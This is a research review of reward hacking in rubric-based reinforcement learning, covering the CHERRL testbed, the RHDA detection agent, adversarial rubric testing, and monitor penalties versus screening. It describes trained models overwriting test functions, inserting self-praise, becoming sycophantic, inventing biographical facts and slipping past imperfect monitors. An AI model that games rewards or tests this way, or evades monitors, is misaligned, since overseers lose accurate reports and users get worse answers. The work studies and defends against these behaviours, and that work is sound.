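On 150 tasks, the attacker exploited 8% of the rubrics written by Opus 5, the lowest rate for any model, and 26% of those written by GPT-5.4-mini, the highest. On 45 tasks selected because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based directly on the certificates withstood all 45 attacks. This suggests that much better rubrics are possible, although the test is partly circular because the oracle used the same certificates.

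Qin and colleagues also tried one generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging. The attacker exploited it on 64% of the 45 tasks, but exploited seven of the eleven models' own rubrics more often. The researchers suggest that specific criteria can guide the attacker. For instance, a criterion that requires a threshold encourages the attacker to state one even if the documents contain none.

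Telling the models to write rubrics that reward faithful use of the evidence helped only partly. Exploitation fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the Sonnet 5 reduction was statistically significant, and that was before any correction for multiple comparisons.

The measured rates also depend heavily on the oracle. When three models checked the same 45 attacks on rubrics by Opus 5, the exploitation rate was 33% according to Opus 5, 67% according to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% according to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody has established which is right. RubricArmor's quality judge makes a similar decision without a certificate. If it had given the same verdicts as Opus 5, it would have dismissed 19 attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol labeled dishonest, and the program would have left those 19 rubrics unchanged.

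These attacks are more extreme than what a policy does at the start of training. In a smaller test, a model that could not see the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. Thirteen tasks had at least one honest answer, and an honest answer got the top score on all 13, while the other five tasks had no honest answers. The study did not include any training, and reinforcement learning puts far more pressure on a rubric than picking the best of five answers does.

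### What an attacker can foresee

Yang and colleagues object that dynamic rubrics adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. This objection applies to every method that reacts to observed rollouts. An attacker who works before training avoids that delay but has to guess what the policy will do.

Some hacks are easy to guess. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed that the rubric rewarded padding simply by adding unneeded material to existing answers. But RubricArmor could easily miss that hack, because it counts an attack only if the answer substantially fails the request, and a padded answer may still be correct. The attack must also earn full marks, whereas GRPO reinforces a response that only scores higher than the policy's others. A trick that raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.8 would therefore spread in training without counting as a successful attack.

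Habits that are harmless in a single answer are even harder to foresee. The counselling policy in the Dynalize experiments began about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and no quality judge would call one such reply a failure. So when a loop ends without a successful attack, the rubric may be sound, or the attacker may have searched for the wrong thing. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) uses a similar method with at most two rounds of repair. It keeps even the tasks whose rubrics the attacker can still beat, on the grounds that they have improved and add variety.

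A stronger attacker could learn by trial and error, as a policy does. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one policy to exploit a fixed reward model while a second model learns to recognise the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An attacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, although its training did not reward flattery. An attacker that tests one rubric at a time would not be looking for that kind of side effect.

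Another option is to keep searching for failures during training, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *RLAC* by training a critic alongside the policy. For each answer, the critic proposes one criterion that the answer probably fails, such as a particular fact or test case, and an outside check decides whether the critic is right. In coding, 42.3% of a frozen critic's test cases exposed real errors at first, but only 33.9% did after the policy had trained against it for three rounds. A critic that kept learning stayed above 39%.

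The frozen critic did worse even though it could read the policy's current answers, which RubricArmor's attacker never sees. The comparison isn't exact, because a repaired criterion may cover a whole class of faults, while the critic must find each fault separately. Wu and colleagues' method also depends on a reliable outside check. When they replaced that check with random verdicts in a biography-writing task, factual accuracy fell slightly below that of the untrained model.

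Even when the hack is known in advance, its timing is hard to predict from the model's behaviour before training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited them. Policies that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. Deng and colleagues could predict the typical step for a larger model, with an error of about 11%, only after fitting a simulator to ten runs of a smaller one. They needed a detector that could already recognise the hack in every rollout to fit the simulator.

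## Finding the start of a hack in training rollouts: CHERRL and its detection agent

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need training runs in which they already know what the hack is and when it began. In ordinary rubric training they know neither, so Wang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, planted the hack themselves. They published their testbed, CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), in June 2026 and used it to test an agent that searches training logs for the step at which a hack began.

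### A bias planted in the judge

CHERRL scores each response with two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. The first applies the rubric in the usual way and gives a clean score between 0 and 1. The second looks only for one particular feature, such as self-praise, and its verdict adds a bonus:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5 \cdot \text{bonus}$$

The bonus is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not. An answer with a clean score of 0.7 and no self-praise receives 0.7, while one with a clean score of 0.4 and self-praise receives 0.9. The policy trains on the combined score, but the researchers log the two parts separately so they can see how much of a rising reward comes from the bonus.

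The team trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench conversations and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints. On each dataset they tried four biases: lexical (particular words or phrases), tone (blessings and kind closing remarks), self-praise, and format (a fixed three-part structure). Six of the eight combinations produced a hack, in which the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced these features on those tasks, so it had few chances to earn the bonus.

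The hacks hurt the policies' performance. Training without a planted bias raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the lexical and tone biases it reached only 44.4 and 43.2, and with the self-praise bias it fell to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, every policy that had hacked on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model. But on Arena-Hard, where another model judges the answers, the policy that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 after training without a bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that hacking habits misled that judge too, in which case a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would not have noticed the problem.

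The clean score also comes from a model. Two authors graded responses from 24 randomly chosen steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. If the policy learned to exploit the clean judge's own errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues observed with a weak judge, CHERRL would record this as an improvement.

### Why the onset is a range of steps

A hack spreads gradually, so its onset depends on the cutoff one chooses. Wang and colleagues set the cutoff using two measurements. The first is the gap $G$, the average difference between the combined and the clean score at a given step. The two scores differ only by the bonus, so the gap is always half the share of responses that earn it. If 20% of responses earn the bonus, the gap is 0.10.

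The second measurement, $M$, is the percentage of high-scoring responses that contain the shortcut, according to a fixed text-matching rule. A response counts as high-scoring if its combined score is at least 0.99. The onset is the first step at which both measurements, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds:

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : \tilde{G}(t) \ge \Delta \ \text{ and } \ \tilde{M}(t) \ge m\}$$

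The team combined three values of $\Delta$ (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four values of $m$ (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). Each of the twelve pairs gives a candidate step. The most frequent candidate is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest mark the ends of an interval.

| Dataset | What earns the bonus | Onset | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing (tone) | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
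| HealthBench | Closing phrases such as "feel free" (lexical) | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Words such as "empower" (lexical) | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure (format) | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

For self-praise on HealthBench, all twelve candidate onset steps lie within six steps of each other. For the format bias, they span 142 steps because the three-part structure spread gradually. In a separate count, the share of responses with this structure reached 20% at step 171, 25% at step 224 and 30% at step 311, so the onset of such a hack depends partly on how onset is defined.

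Neither threshold requires the clean score to fall. The bonus also makes it easier for a response to enter the high-scoring group, lowering the clean score required from 0.99 to 0.49. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut starts to increase reward on a large scale, which may be before the answers get worse.

As a check, five of the authors labelled 120 responses from four runs without knowing which step each came from. All five agreed on 85 responses, and most disagreements on the rest were small. This shows that people can recognise a shortcut consistently once they have its description. The paper reports only the agreement, not whether the labels changed around the reference onset.

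### Why some shortcuts spread sooner

Wang and colleagues call the speed with which a policy finds a bias its discoverability. They propose that a policy finds a shortcut sooner if the shortcut already tends to appear in good answers. To measure this, they took the responses from the first 60 steps, before any hack had begun, and counted a response as successful if its clean score exceeded 0.5. If the shortcut occurs in a share $s$ of the successful responses and a share $w$ of the rest, the odds ratio is the first group's odds divided by the second's:

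$$\text{OR} = \frac{s}{1-s} \Big/ \frac{w}{1-w}$$

If 20% of the successful responses contain the shortcut and 30% of the others do, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the odds ratio is 0.58. Self-praise had about this ratio on both datasets, so it was more common in weak answers, and it took hold last. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, which suggests a link but, with so few runs, falls just short of conventional significance.

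The team also claims that the relationship holds for other bonus sizes, but its figures don't support this. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), yet its onset came much later (step 316 against 133). The same reversal occurred with a bonus of 1.0. Larger bonuses did make the HealthBench lexical bias start earlier, moving its onset from step 133 to 91 to 70.

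A rival account comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, who trained a small model on mathematics with judges that had natural flaws. Some of these judges accepted a lone curly bracket as a correct answer. The researchers predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first from what they call exposure, the expected number of rewarded responses per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

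Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of them that contain the pattern before training, and FPR is the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about six times per step.

In all 12 of the main runs in which a hack took hold, it was the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right one in six of these runs, and ranking them by the policy's production rate alone did so in two. Hacks began earlier at higher exposure, roughly in inverse proportion. The policy almost never produced such patterns naturally, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it beforehand to write them at controlled rates.

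CHERRL's second judge checks for exactly the planted feature, so its acceptance rate should be high for every bias. If Lyu and colleagues are right, the order of the onsets would then mainly reflect how often the policy used each shortcut at the start. The odds ratio doesn't measure this. A shortcut that appears in 0.2% of successful responses and 0.3% of the others has a ratio of 0.67, and the ratio would be similar if both rates were a hundred times higher. Frequency also explains the two runs without a hack better than the odds ratio does, and Wang and colleagues themselves use it to explain those runs. They don't report starting frequencies for the six hacked runs, so their data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

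Both factors may matter. In GRPO, a shortcut gains from the bonus but loses if the responses that contain it are otherwise worse than the group average. Lyu and colleagues slightly improved their predictions of which patterns would take hold by adding a similar comparison with the average to their formula.

Onset also varies by chance. In a study of coding tasks, Deng and colleagues ran each of eight training recipes ten times, and the median onset in five of the runs differed from the median in the other five by 24% on average. CHERRL has one run per setting at its standard bonus, so the 23-step gap between the two earliest onsets may be due to chance. The gap between step 68 and step 478 is much harder to explain that way.

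Wang and colleagues treat what happens after onset separately and call it exploitability. In five of the six runs, the shortcut's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. In the HealthBench lexical run, it went from 20% to 60% of responses in 18 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%.

To find out why, the team directly asked the untrained policy for each kind of response 300 times. It succeeded in 100% of attempts for the lexical bias, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but 66% for format. The team concludes that the policy exploits a bias more slowly if it has trouble producing the pattern. This is plausible, but it rests on one slow run. Lack of skill also wouldn't keep the policy from using the structure in more than 30% of its responses, since it could already produce it in about two thirds of attempts when asked.

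### How the agent searches a log

The Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) is a language model that investigates a finished training log with software tools. It sees the training step, prompt, response, combined score and rubric for each rollout. It does not see the clean score, the bonus, or the rule that identifies the shortcut. It has four groups of tools:

- *Inspect* opens chosen steps and samples rollouts from them.
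- *Analyze* measures surface features, such as which words go with high scores, and checks for signs of known biases.
- *Compute* runs Python code that the agent writes for its own tests.
- *Reason* keeps a record of hypotheses and issues the final alert, which contains the onset step, the evidence and an explanation.

The agent starts with a broad search of the training run, then narrows it. In one trace from the HealthBench lexical run, it first sampled rollouts from early, middle and late steps and noticed that late answers tended to end with "feel free". It then counted this phrase at several steps to find where it was becoming more frequent, and examined those steps closely. It gave step 91 as the onset, which matches the reference. If such checks support no hypothesis, the agent can finish without an alert.

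Comparing early and late rollouts is essential here, because a medical answer that ends by inviting further questions is unremarkable on its own. However, comparing only the first and last steps is not enough to date the change. In a trace from the agent's development, a version with a different underlying model compared only those two steps in the VerInstruct lexical log. It recognised the hack but gave the final step, 631, as its start, which was 515 steps late.

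The number of tool calls the agent can make matters for the same reason. When Wang and colleagues allowed only a few, the agent tended to place the start of the self-praise hack on VerInstruct and the tone hack on HealthBench near the end of the log, where the hack was already obvious. With more calls, it named steps closer to the true onset. The improvement was not steady in every run, because a slow change in style or length can resemble the planted hack.

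### How far off the detectors were

The team compared the agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, which received the same logs and could write its own analysis scripts. They also tested two simple monitors that read three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. These had no tools and no memory of earlier steps. Errors in the table are distances in training steps from the reference onset:

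| Detector | Total error, six runs | Median error | Total distance outside intervals | Runs missed | Cost per log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 6.5 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 15 | 20 | 0 | not reported |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 18.5 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet | 269 | 14.5 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 274 | 20.5 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
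| Claude Code with Haiku | 420 | 31.5 | 329 | 0 | $0.46 |
| Step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 53 | 172 | 3 | $0.003 |
| Step monitor with scores | 300 (three runs) | 74 | 255 | 3 | $0.003 |

The agent's total error was 120 steps, while naming the same step for every run would produce an error of at least 964. The agent also did better than Claude Code with the same underlying model, so its advantage comes at least partly from its tools and procedure. The format run accounts for 82 of the 120 steps, although the agent's answer there still fell inside the reference interval.

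Total error exaggerates some of the other differences because one bad run can dominate it. For Claude Code with Haiku, 302 of the 420 steps of error come from the self-praise run on HealthBench, where it mistook growing length for the hack. With Opus, 180 of 274 come from the format run. All four versions of Claude Code had a median error of no more than about 32 steps.

Both step monitors missed all three HealthBench hacks, and access to the scores did not help. Sampling can't be the main reason, because the shortcut spread quickly after onset. The later samples must have been full of it, but each one looked acceptable on its own. The comparison with the agent is a little unfair, because the monitors used about a sixteenth as many tokens. It would have been useful to test a monitor that reads sixteen times as many examples, or one that also receives a few early responses for comparison.

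The team repeated the detection on four of the logs. The agent's predictions typically varied by about 8 steps, Opus's by 7 and Haiku's by 14, while the step monitors' predictions varied by more than 100. Consistent predictions can still be inaccurate. Haiku's large error was on one of these four logs, and running the detector again would not have revealed it.

The agent identified when a hack began more reliably than it identified what the hack was. For the HealthBench lexical bias, it reported "length inflation" with one underlying model and "self-praise framing" with the other, although both reports cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence. For the tone bias, it reported that responses were padded with comments about the answer. Claude Code with Sonnet correctly described that hack as a conversational closing and placed its onset at exactly step 68.

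RHDA gives a good date for the start of the hack, which a developer can use to go back to an earlier checkpoint, but writing a prohibition requires an accurate description of the hack. A prohibition on length would have penalized thorough answers and still allowed short ones to end with "feel free".

### Clean logs and live training

All six test logs contained a hack, so a detector that always raises an alarm would have had a perfect detection rate. Logs also existed for two runs in which the planted bias didn't take hold and for control runs without any bias, but Wang and colleagues report no test on them, so the agent's false-alarm rate is unknown.

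The false-alarm rate on clean runs could determine whether the agent is useful. Suppose that 20 of 100 training runs contain a hack, and the agent flags all 20 but also flags 30% of the clean runs. It would then raise 20 real alarms and 24 false ones. Clean training also changes a policy's style, so an agent that looks for changes will always find some in clean runs.

The agent also worked in hindsight, from logs that continued past the onset, in one case for more than 500 steps. In the successful traces, it used these later steps to confirm that the pattern persisted. When the agent reports step 91, it identifies when the hack began but not how soon it could have raised an alarm during training. Running it repeatedly on a growing log would measure this delay. If it detected the hack by step 130, there would still be time to intervene, but a detection at step 600 would mostly help to choose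 a checkpoint.

The planted biases are easier to detect than many natural ones because each run had only one, which gave a large, fixed bonus and left clear marks in the text. Wang and colleagues leave combinations of biases to future work and acknowledge that their analysis rests mainly on a single 4-billion-parameter policy. They also caution that subtler hacks may require people or stronger outside evaluation. They used the VerInstruct lexical log both to develop and to test the agent, so the results may somewhat overstate its performance.

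### Other detectors

Most detectors from 2026 examine single responses, and their accuracy depends heavily on the material. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined existing datasets and tested six language models on about 5,000 responses and tool-use transcripts, mostly from coding and similar tasks. The best models were more than 93% accurate. But on the two datasets of long tool-use transcripts, the share of hacks caught by the four strongest models with complete results was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other datasets.

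False-alarm rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. Even at 2.2%, if 1% of rollouts contain a hack and the detector catches them all, about two thirds of its alarms will be false. Counting alarms over time helps, because a constant rate of false alarms doesn't produce a rising trend. If the hack spreads from 1% to 5% of rollouts, alarms rise from about 32 to 71 per thousand rollouts.

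*BenchShield* (2026) reports a much worse result on agent transcripts. A model that read only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of legitimate runs. The paper attributes this to missing information. Its labels rely on the grader's source code and on records of how the outcome came about, and a transcript contains neither. RHDA's logs are similarly limited, since they don't show which criteria the judge marked as met.

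One way to supply some of this context is to tell the detector how the evaluation works. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives its judge a description of the training environment and a general definition of reward hacking, but not the specific hack. It also instructs the judge to ignore the policy's own account of what it did and consider only what the response does, which should make the judge harder to mislead with self-praise.

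Another approach is to have the detector read several transcripts together and flag those that appear to hack. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) takes this approach with TRACE, a benchmark it introduced of 517 coding transcripts. According to Quan and colleagues, such comparisons improve detection. But if the transcripts all come from the same training step and most of them contain the hack, an honest transcript may stand out instead. RHDA avoids this problem because its comparison includes steps from before the hack.

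*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for signs of hacking in a model's internal activations, rather than its text, while the model writes. The researchers trained the classifier on one model fine-tuned entirely on reward hacks and another fine-tuned on ordinary data, then tested it on models trained on mixtures of the two. Training the classifier requires examples of hacking in advance, which are hard to supply for an unknown hack.

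Score curves are another signal. *Rubric Dropout* treats a growing gap between the training judge's scores and a stronger judge's scores as the sign of hacking. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's curve by a constant, so it can't make the two curves diverge. This holds only if the bias affects all responses equally. A judge that penalizes long answers will give lower scores as answers get longer, even if their quality stays the same. Such curves can show that something is wrong but not which behaviour is responsible, and the same is true of the self-internalization gap, which Mahmoud and colleagues use to decide when to stop training.

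### Rubric writers that read rollouts

Wang and colleagues argue that dynamic rubrics and negative constraints can help mitigate reward hacking but do not directly address how to detect it from raw rollouts. They cite OnlineRubrics for dynamic rubrics and DR Tulu for negative constraints. Taken literally, this understates what both methods do. OnlineRubrics' extractor and DR Tulu's rubric writer read rollouts at every training step and describe faults that nobody named in advance, as does Dynalize's proposer. When OnlineRubrics uses the initial model as its control, it also compares late behaviour with early behaviour, the comparison that made RHDA successful.

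The claim is correct in a narrower sense. None of these methods reports when a behaviour began or tracks its frequency over time, and their papers do not measure how many hacks the methods miss. *CARE* comes closest, with an audit that checks only whether the reported hacks were real. The CHERRL experiments do measure misses, on six known hacks.

A researcher could put OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu through the same test by running either method in CHERRL with the bonus switched on, recording the step at which a criterion against the planted feature first appears, and checking whether the feature then becomes rarer. If the method failed to stop the hack, the experiment would show whether it missed the hack or penalized it too little, since a penalty of less than 0.5 points can't cancel the bonus. Wang and colleagues did not test any remedy and name doing so as the natural next step. *RubricArmor*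 and Lyu and colleagues' paper both cite the CHERRL study, but neither tests a remedy in CHERRL.

Beigi and colleagues did connect detection to training in a different setting. They train a model to recognise exploits and use it to control how much reward a suspicious response receives. They report less exploitation across flattery, excessive length and gamed coding tasks, with equal or better task performance. But their detector learns from exploits of one fixed reward model, whereas a rubric judge applies different criteria to each prompt.

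Lyu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that one correct detection is not enough. They repeated the training in two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, starting only 10 and 20 steps later than the original hack had. In several other runs, a second pattern that the judge accepted more readily overtook the first without any intervention. RHDA reports a single onset, so a developer would have to run it again after each repair, on a log that may still contain traces of the old hack.

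## Turning detections into training signals: an experiment with penalties and screening

RHDA reports what it found to a developer, who then has to change the reward. A detector can also act on training directly whenever it flags a response. In *Steering RL Training* (December 2025), Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda compared two ways of doing this in a coding task. A penalty lowers the reward of a flagged response, while screening leaves the response out of the update. They ran each setting three times. Their follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps, and some of the encouraging early results did not hold up.

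### A test that the policy can replace

The policy, Qwen3-4B with its reasoning switched off, attempted medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Each prompt named the function that would test the solution. If the policy's code defined a function with the same name, that function replaced the real test. Passing the test earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5, so a wrong solution with a fake test could earn 3.5 points, as much as a correct one.

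Wong and colleagues counted a response as a hack if it passed its own version of the test but failed the real one. Before training, the policy hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. Nobody told it about the loophole, but in every run without a detector it learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test.

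The team calls its detectors monitors and compared four kinds:

- The ground-truth monitor runs the real tests, so it labels every response correctly.
- The weakened ground-truth monitor uses the same labels, but a program flips some of them at random to bring accuracy down to 90% or 70%.
- The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The team trained it on responses from models that had already learned this hack or similar ones.
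- The model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the prompt and the response. Its instructions list replacing the test function among the possible hacks.

### Penalties and screening compared

Let $m_i$ be 1 if the monitor flags response $i$ and 0 if not. The penalty equals the reward for a correct solution:

$$r_i' = r_i - 3\,m_i$$

A detected hack therefore keeps only its 0.5 points for formatting. Screening leaves the rewards unchanged but computes the group's mean and standard deviation from the unflagged responses only, and gives flagged responses an advantage of zero.

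| Monitor | Hacking with penalties | Hacking with screening | Coding performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | About 0% | 0.9% | Above training without the loophole |
| Ground truth at 90% or 70% accuracy | Took hold in one of six runs | More than with penalties | Lower with penalties than with screening |
| Probe | 0% | Took hold in one of three runs | Above the judge's |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not take hold | Took hold in two of three runs | Well below the probe's and ground truth's |

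The first row shows that this hack can be removed without reducing coding ability. Performance even exceeded that of training without the loophole, which the team could not explain. Penalties looked like the safer choice with every monitor, but there were only three runs per setting. One of the six runs with weakened labels failed, at 90% accuracy rather than 70%, most likely by chance.

It is odd that screening with perfect labels left any hacking, because no hack ever contributed to an update. With ten longer runs, the follow-up study found the problem to be much larger, and hacking took hold in four of them. The cause lies in the correct solutions that also replace the test. They are not hacks by the team's definition, so screening keeps them, and training reinforces everything in them. A group of four responses illustrates this:

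| Response | Reward | Advantage without a monitor | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.5 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Correct, but replaces the test | 3.5 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.71 |
| Hack | 3.5 | +0.58 | −1.00 | none |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.41 |

With the penalty, training encourages replacing the test in one response and discourages it in another, so the two effects roughly cancel. Screening stops rewarding the hack but does not discourage it, so only the encouragement from the other response remains. The policy gets steadily better at replacing the test, and when it cannot solve a problem, the same habit produces a hack.

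A rubric could have the same gap. If a program screens out answers in which self-praise misled the judge but keeps good answers that contain it, training could spread self-praise through the good answers. A broader criterion that flags self-praise even when it did no harm would avoid this but would raise more false alarms.

### Why an inaccurate monitor can still help

Training responds to averages over thousands of rollouts, so a monitor does not have to be right about each one. If it flags hacks at a higher rate than honest solutions, penalizing flagged responses lowers the relative reward for hacking. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught about 85–95% of hacks during training, but its overall accuracy was about 50%. While hacks are rare, that accuracy means it flags around half of the honest responses. Penalties based on its flags make hacking unlikely to spread, but they also lower the reward for many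 honest solutions.

Wrongly flagging a correct solution does more damage with penalties than with screening. GRPO applies the advantage to the whole response, so the penalty makes even the correct lines less likely, whereas screening only removes the example from training. At the same monitor accuracy, policies trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). Monitor accuracy correlated with coding performance under both methods, at 0.75 for penalties and 0.83 for screening.

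Screening failed differently in one run with the probe, where the monitor began flagging more than half of all rollouts. The few hacks it missed then made up a large part of the remaining rollouts, and hacking spread within a few steps.

The weakened ground-truth monitor also overstates how well a real detector would work, because its errors are random and a policy cannot learn which responses will escape a penalty, whereas real monitors make systematic mistakes. In the follow-up, ordinary penalties from a probe or a model judge failed in most runs, and coding performance ended far below that of training without the loophole. Monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as these real monitors or better, even where the real ones had been at least as accurate before training.

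Part of this reversal probably comes from the information the monitors were given. *Steering RL Training* trained its probe on examples of the hack and gave its judge a description of it. The follow-up trained its standard probe on general datasets on deception and flattery, and gave its judges only a general description of reward hacking. When the follow-up trained a probe on examples from three earlier runs, the probe again suppressed the hack. A developer facing an unknown hack is closer to the follow-up's standard setup, which is the less favourable one.

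A judge's accuracy before training was also a poor guide to the results of training with it. In a preliminary test, Qwen3-235B and GLM 5.1 each caught 67% of hacks, and their overall accuracy was 86% and 85%. But the policy trained with GLM 5.1 as its monitor solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3-235B. An audit of a rubric judge on old responses, like the comparisons with human graders in several of the rubric studies, could miss such a difference.

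A larger penalty suppressed hacking more reliably but also caused some runs to degenerate. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs degenerated, with the policy mostly giving up on the problems and writing trivial code that the probe did not flag. The same kind of shortcut appeared in the safety training of tool-using agents, where a policy could satisfy prohibitions by doing less.

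### Methods that need no detector

*Steering RL Training* also tested inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues introduced in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) for cases where better oversight is too expensive or infeasible. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the instruction before using the model. The hope is that the policy learns to hack when told to, rather than in general.

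The team tried several instructions. One told the policy that its sole objective was to pass the tests, another invited it to exploit any loophole it saw, and a third described the loophole outright. As intended, the policy hacked during nearly all of these runs. Once the team removed the instruction, some policies rarely hacked, while others had learned the behaviour almost completely. Combining the first and third instructions protected best against this but reduced coding performance the most.

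That combination needs no detector during training, but somebody must already know the loophole well enough to describe it. A general invitation to exploit the reward doesn't require that knowledge. It might be hard to word in rubric training, though, because the policy could take "please the grader" as ordinary advice to write a good answer. Neither study tested inoculation on rubrics.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a version of the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR, extended the comparison to medical conversations. It reports that the best interventions matched training without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. The longer study concludes more cautiously that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

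*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* instead adds a term to the training objective that keeps the policy's predictions of the prompt close to the original model's, while leaving its responses free to change. The reasoning is that a policy that still represents the task as the original model did is less likely to replace it with a different one. Hack rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%. The method doesn't require a description of the hack, but it is unlikely to correct a bad habit, such as flattery, that the original model already had.

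Training on easier problems also reduced hacking. The policy initially succeeded in about 20% of attempts on the standard training set and 49% on an easier one. Without a monitor, hacking took hold in every run on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier set, where it also began about 70 steps later. A policy that can earn the reward by solving the problems has less to gain from a loophole. This should apply to rubrics too, since it depends on how the rewards for honest and hacking responses compare, not on how a program scores them.

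### From failed tests to matters of taste

Two other environments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* are closer to rubric training. In the medical one, a patient's question ends with a leading suggestion, which is wrong half the time. The policy gets 1 point for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with a mistaken patient. It learned to be sycophantic, even though it could have scored higher by answering correctly.

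A standard probe did not reduce this behaviour, and a standard judge reduced it only partly. The team then chose easier questions, made the monitors flag more readily, replaced the judge with a stronger one, and switched the probe from penalties to screening. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to the level seen in training without the loophole, and accuracy barely fell. In a test on labelled responses, the probe setting they used caught 75% of sycophantic answers but also wrongly flagged 48% of the others. So many false alarms do less harm when the probe is used for screening than when it is used for penalties.

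In the remaining environment, the policy writes short biographies and earns points for the number of facts, the share of them that are true, and general quality. The loophole is simply that the number of facts counts double. The policy responded by inventing them:

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
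| Detail counts double | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Detail counts double, standard judge as monitor | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Detail counts double, improved judge as monitor | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

This resembles the medical rubrics that gave most of their weight to facts an answer should contain. The improved monitor stopped the policy from filling biographies with invented facts, but correcting the weights led to considerably more accurate biographies. When a developer can see that a rubric rewards something too much, fixing the rubric is better than having a monitor catch the results.

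Even the corrected reward gives the worse policy a higher total. With equal weights, the inventive policy's three scores add up to 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the policy trained on equal weights. Wong and colleagues recognised the hack because they looked at the scores separately and defined it as high detail combined with low correctness. A rubric reward provides only a single total, which would have hidden the hack.

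The difference between penalties and screening should carry over to rubric training, because it follows from how GRPO computes advantages. The harm from false alarms should carry over too. But hacks that exploit a judge's taste lack a comparable ground truth. A program can establish that a solution fails the real tests, and an encyclopedia can settle most dates in a biography, but no such check can settle whether an answer is too long, whether a closing remark is warm or ingratiating, or whether the counsellor's "Okay" has become a tic. For these hacks, a developer can measure a monitor only against other opinions, from people or models.

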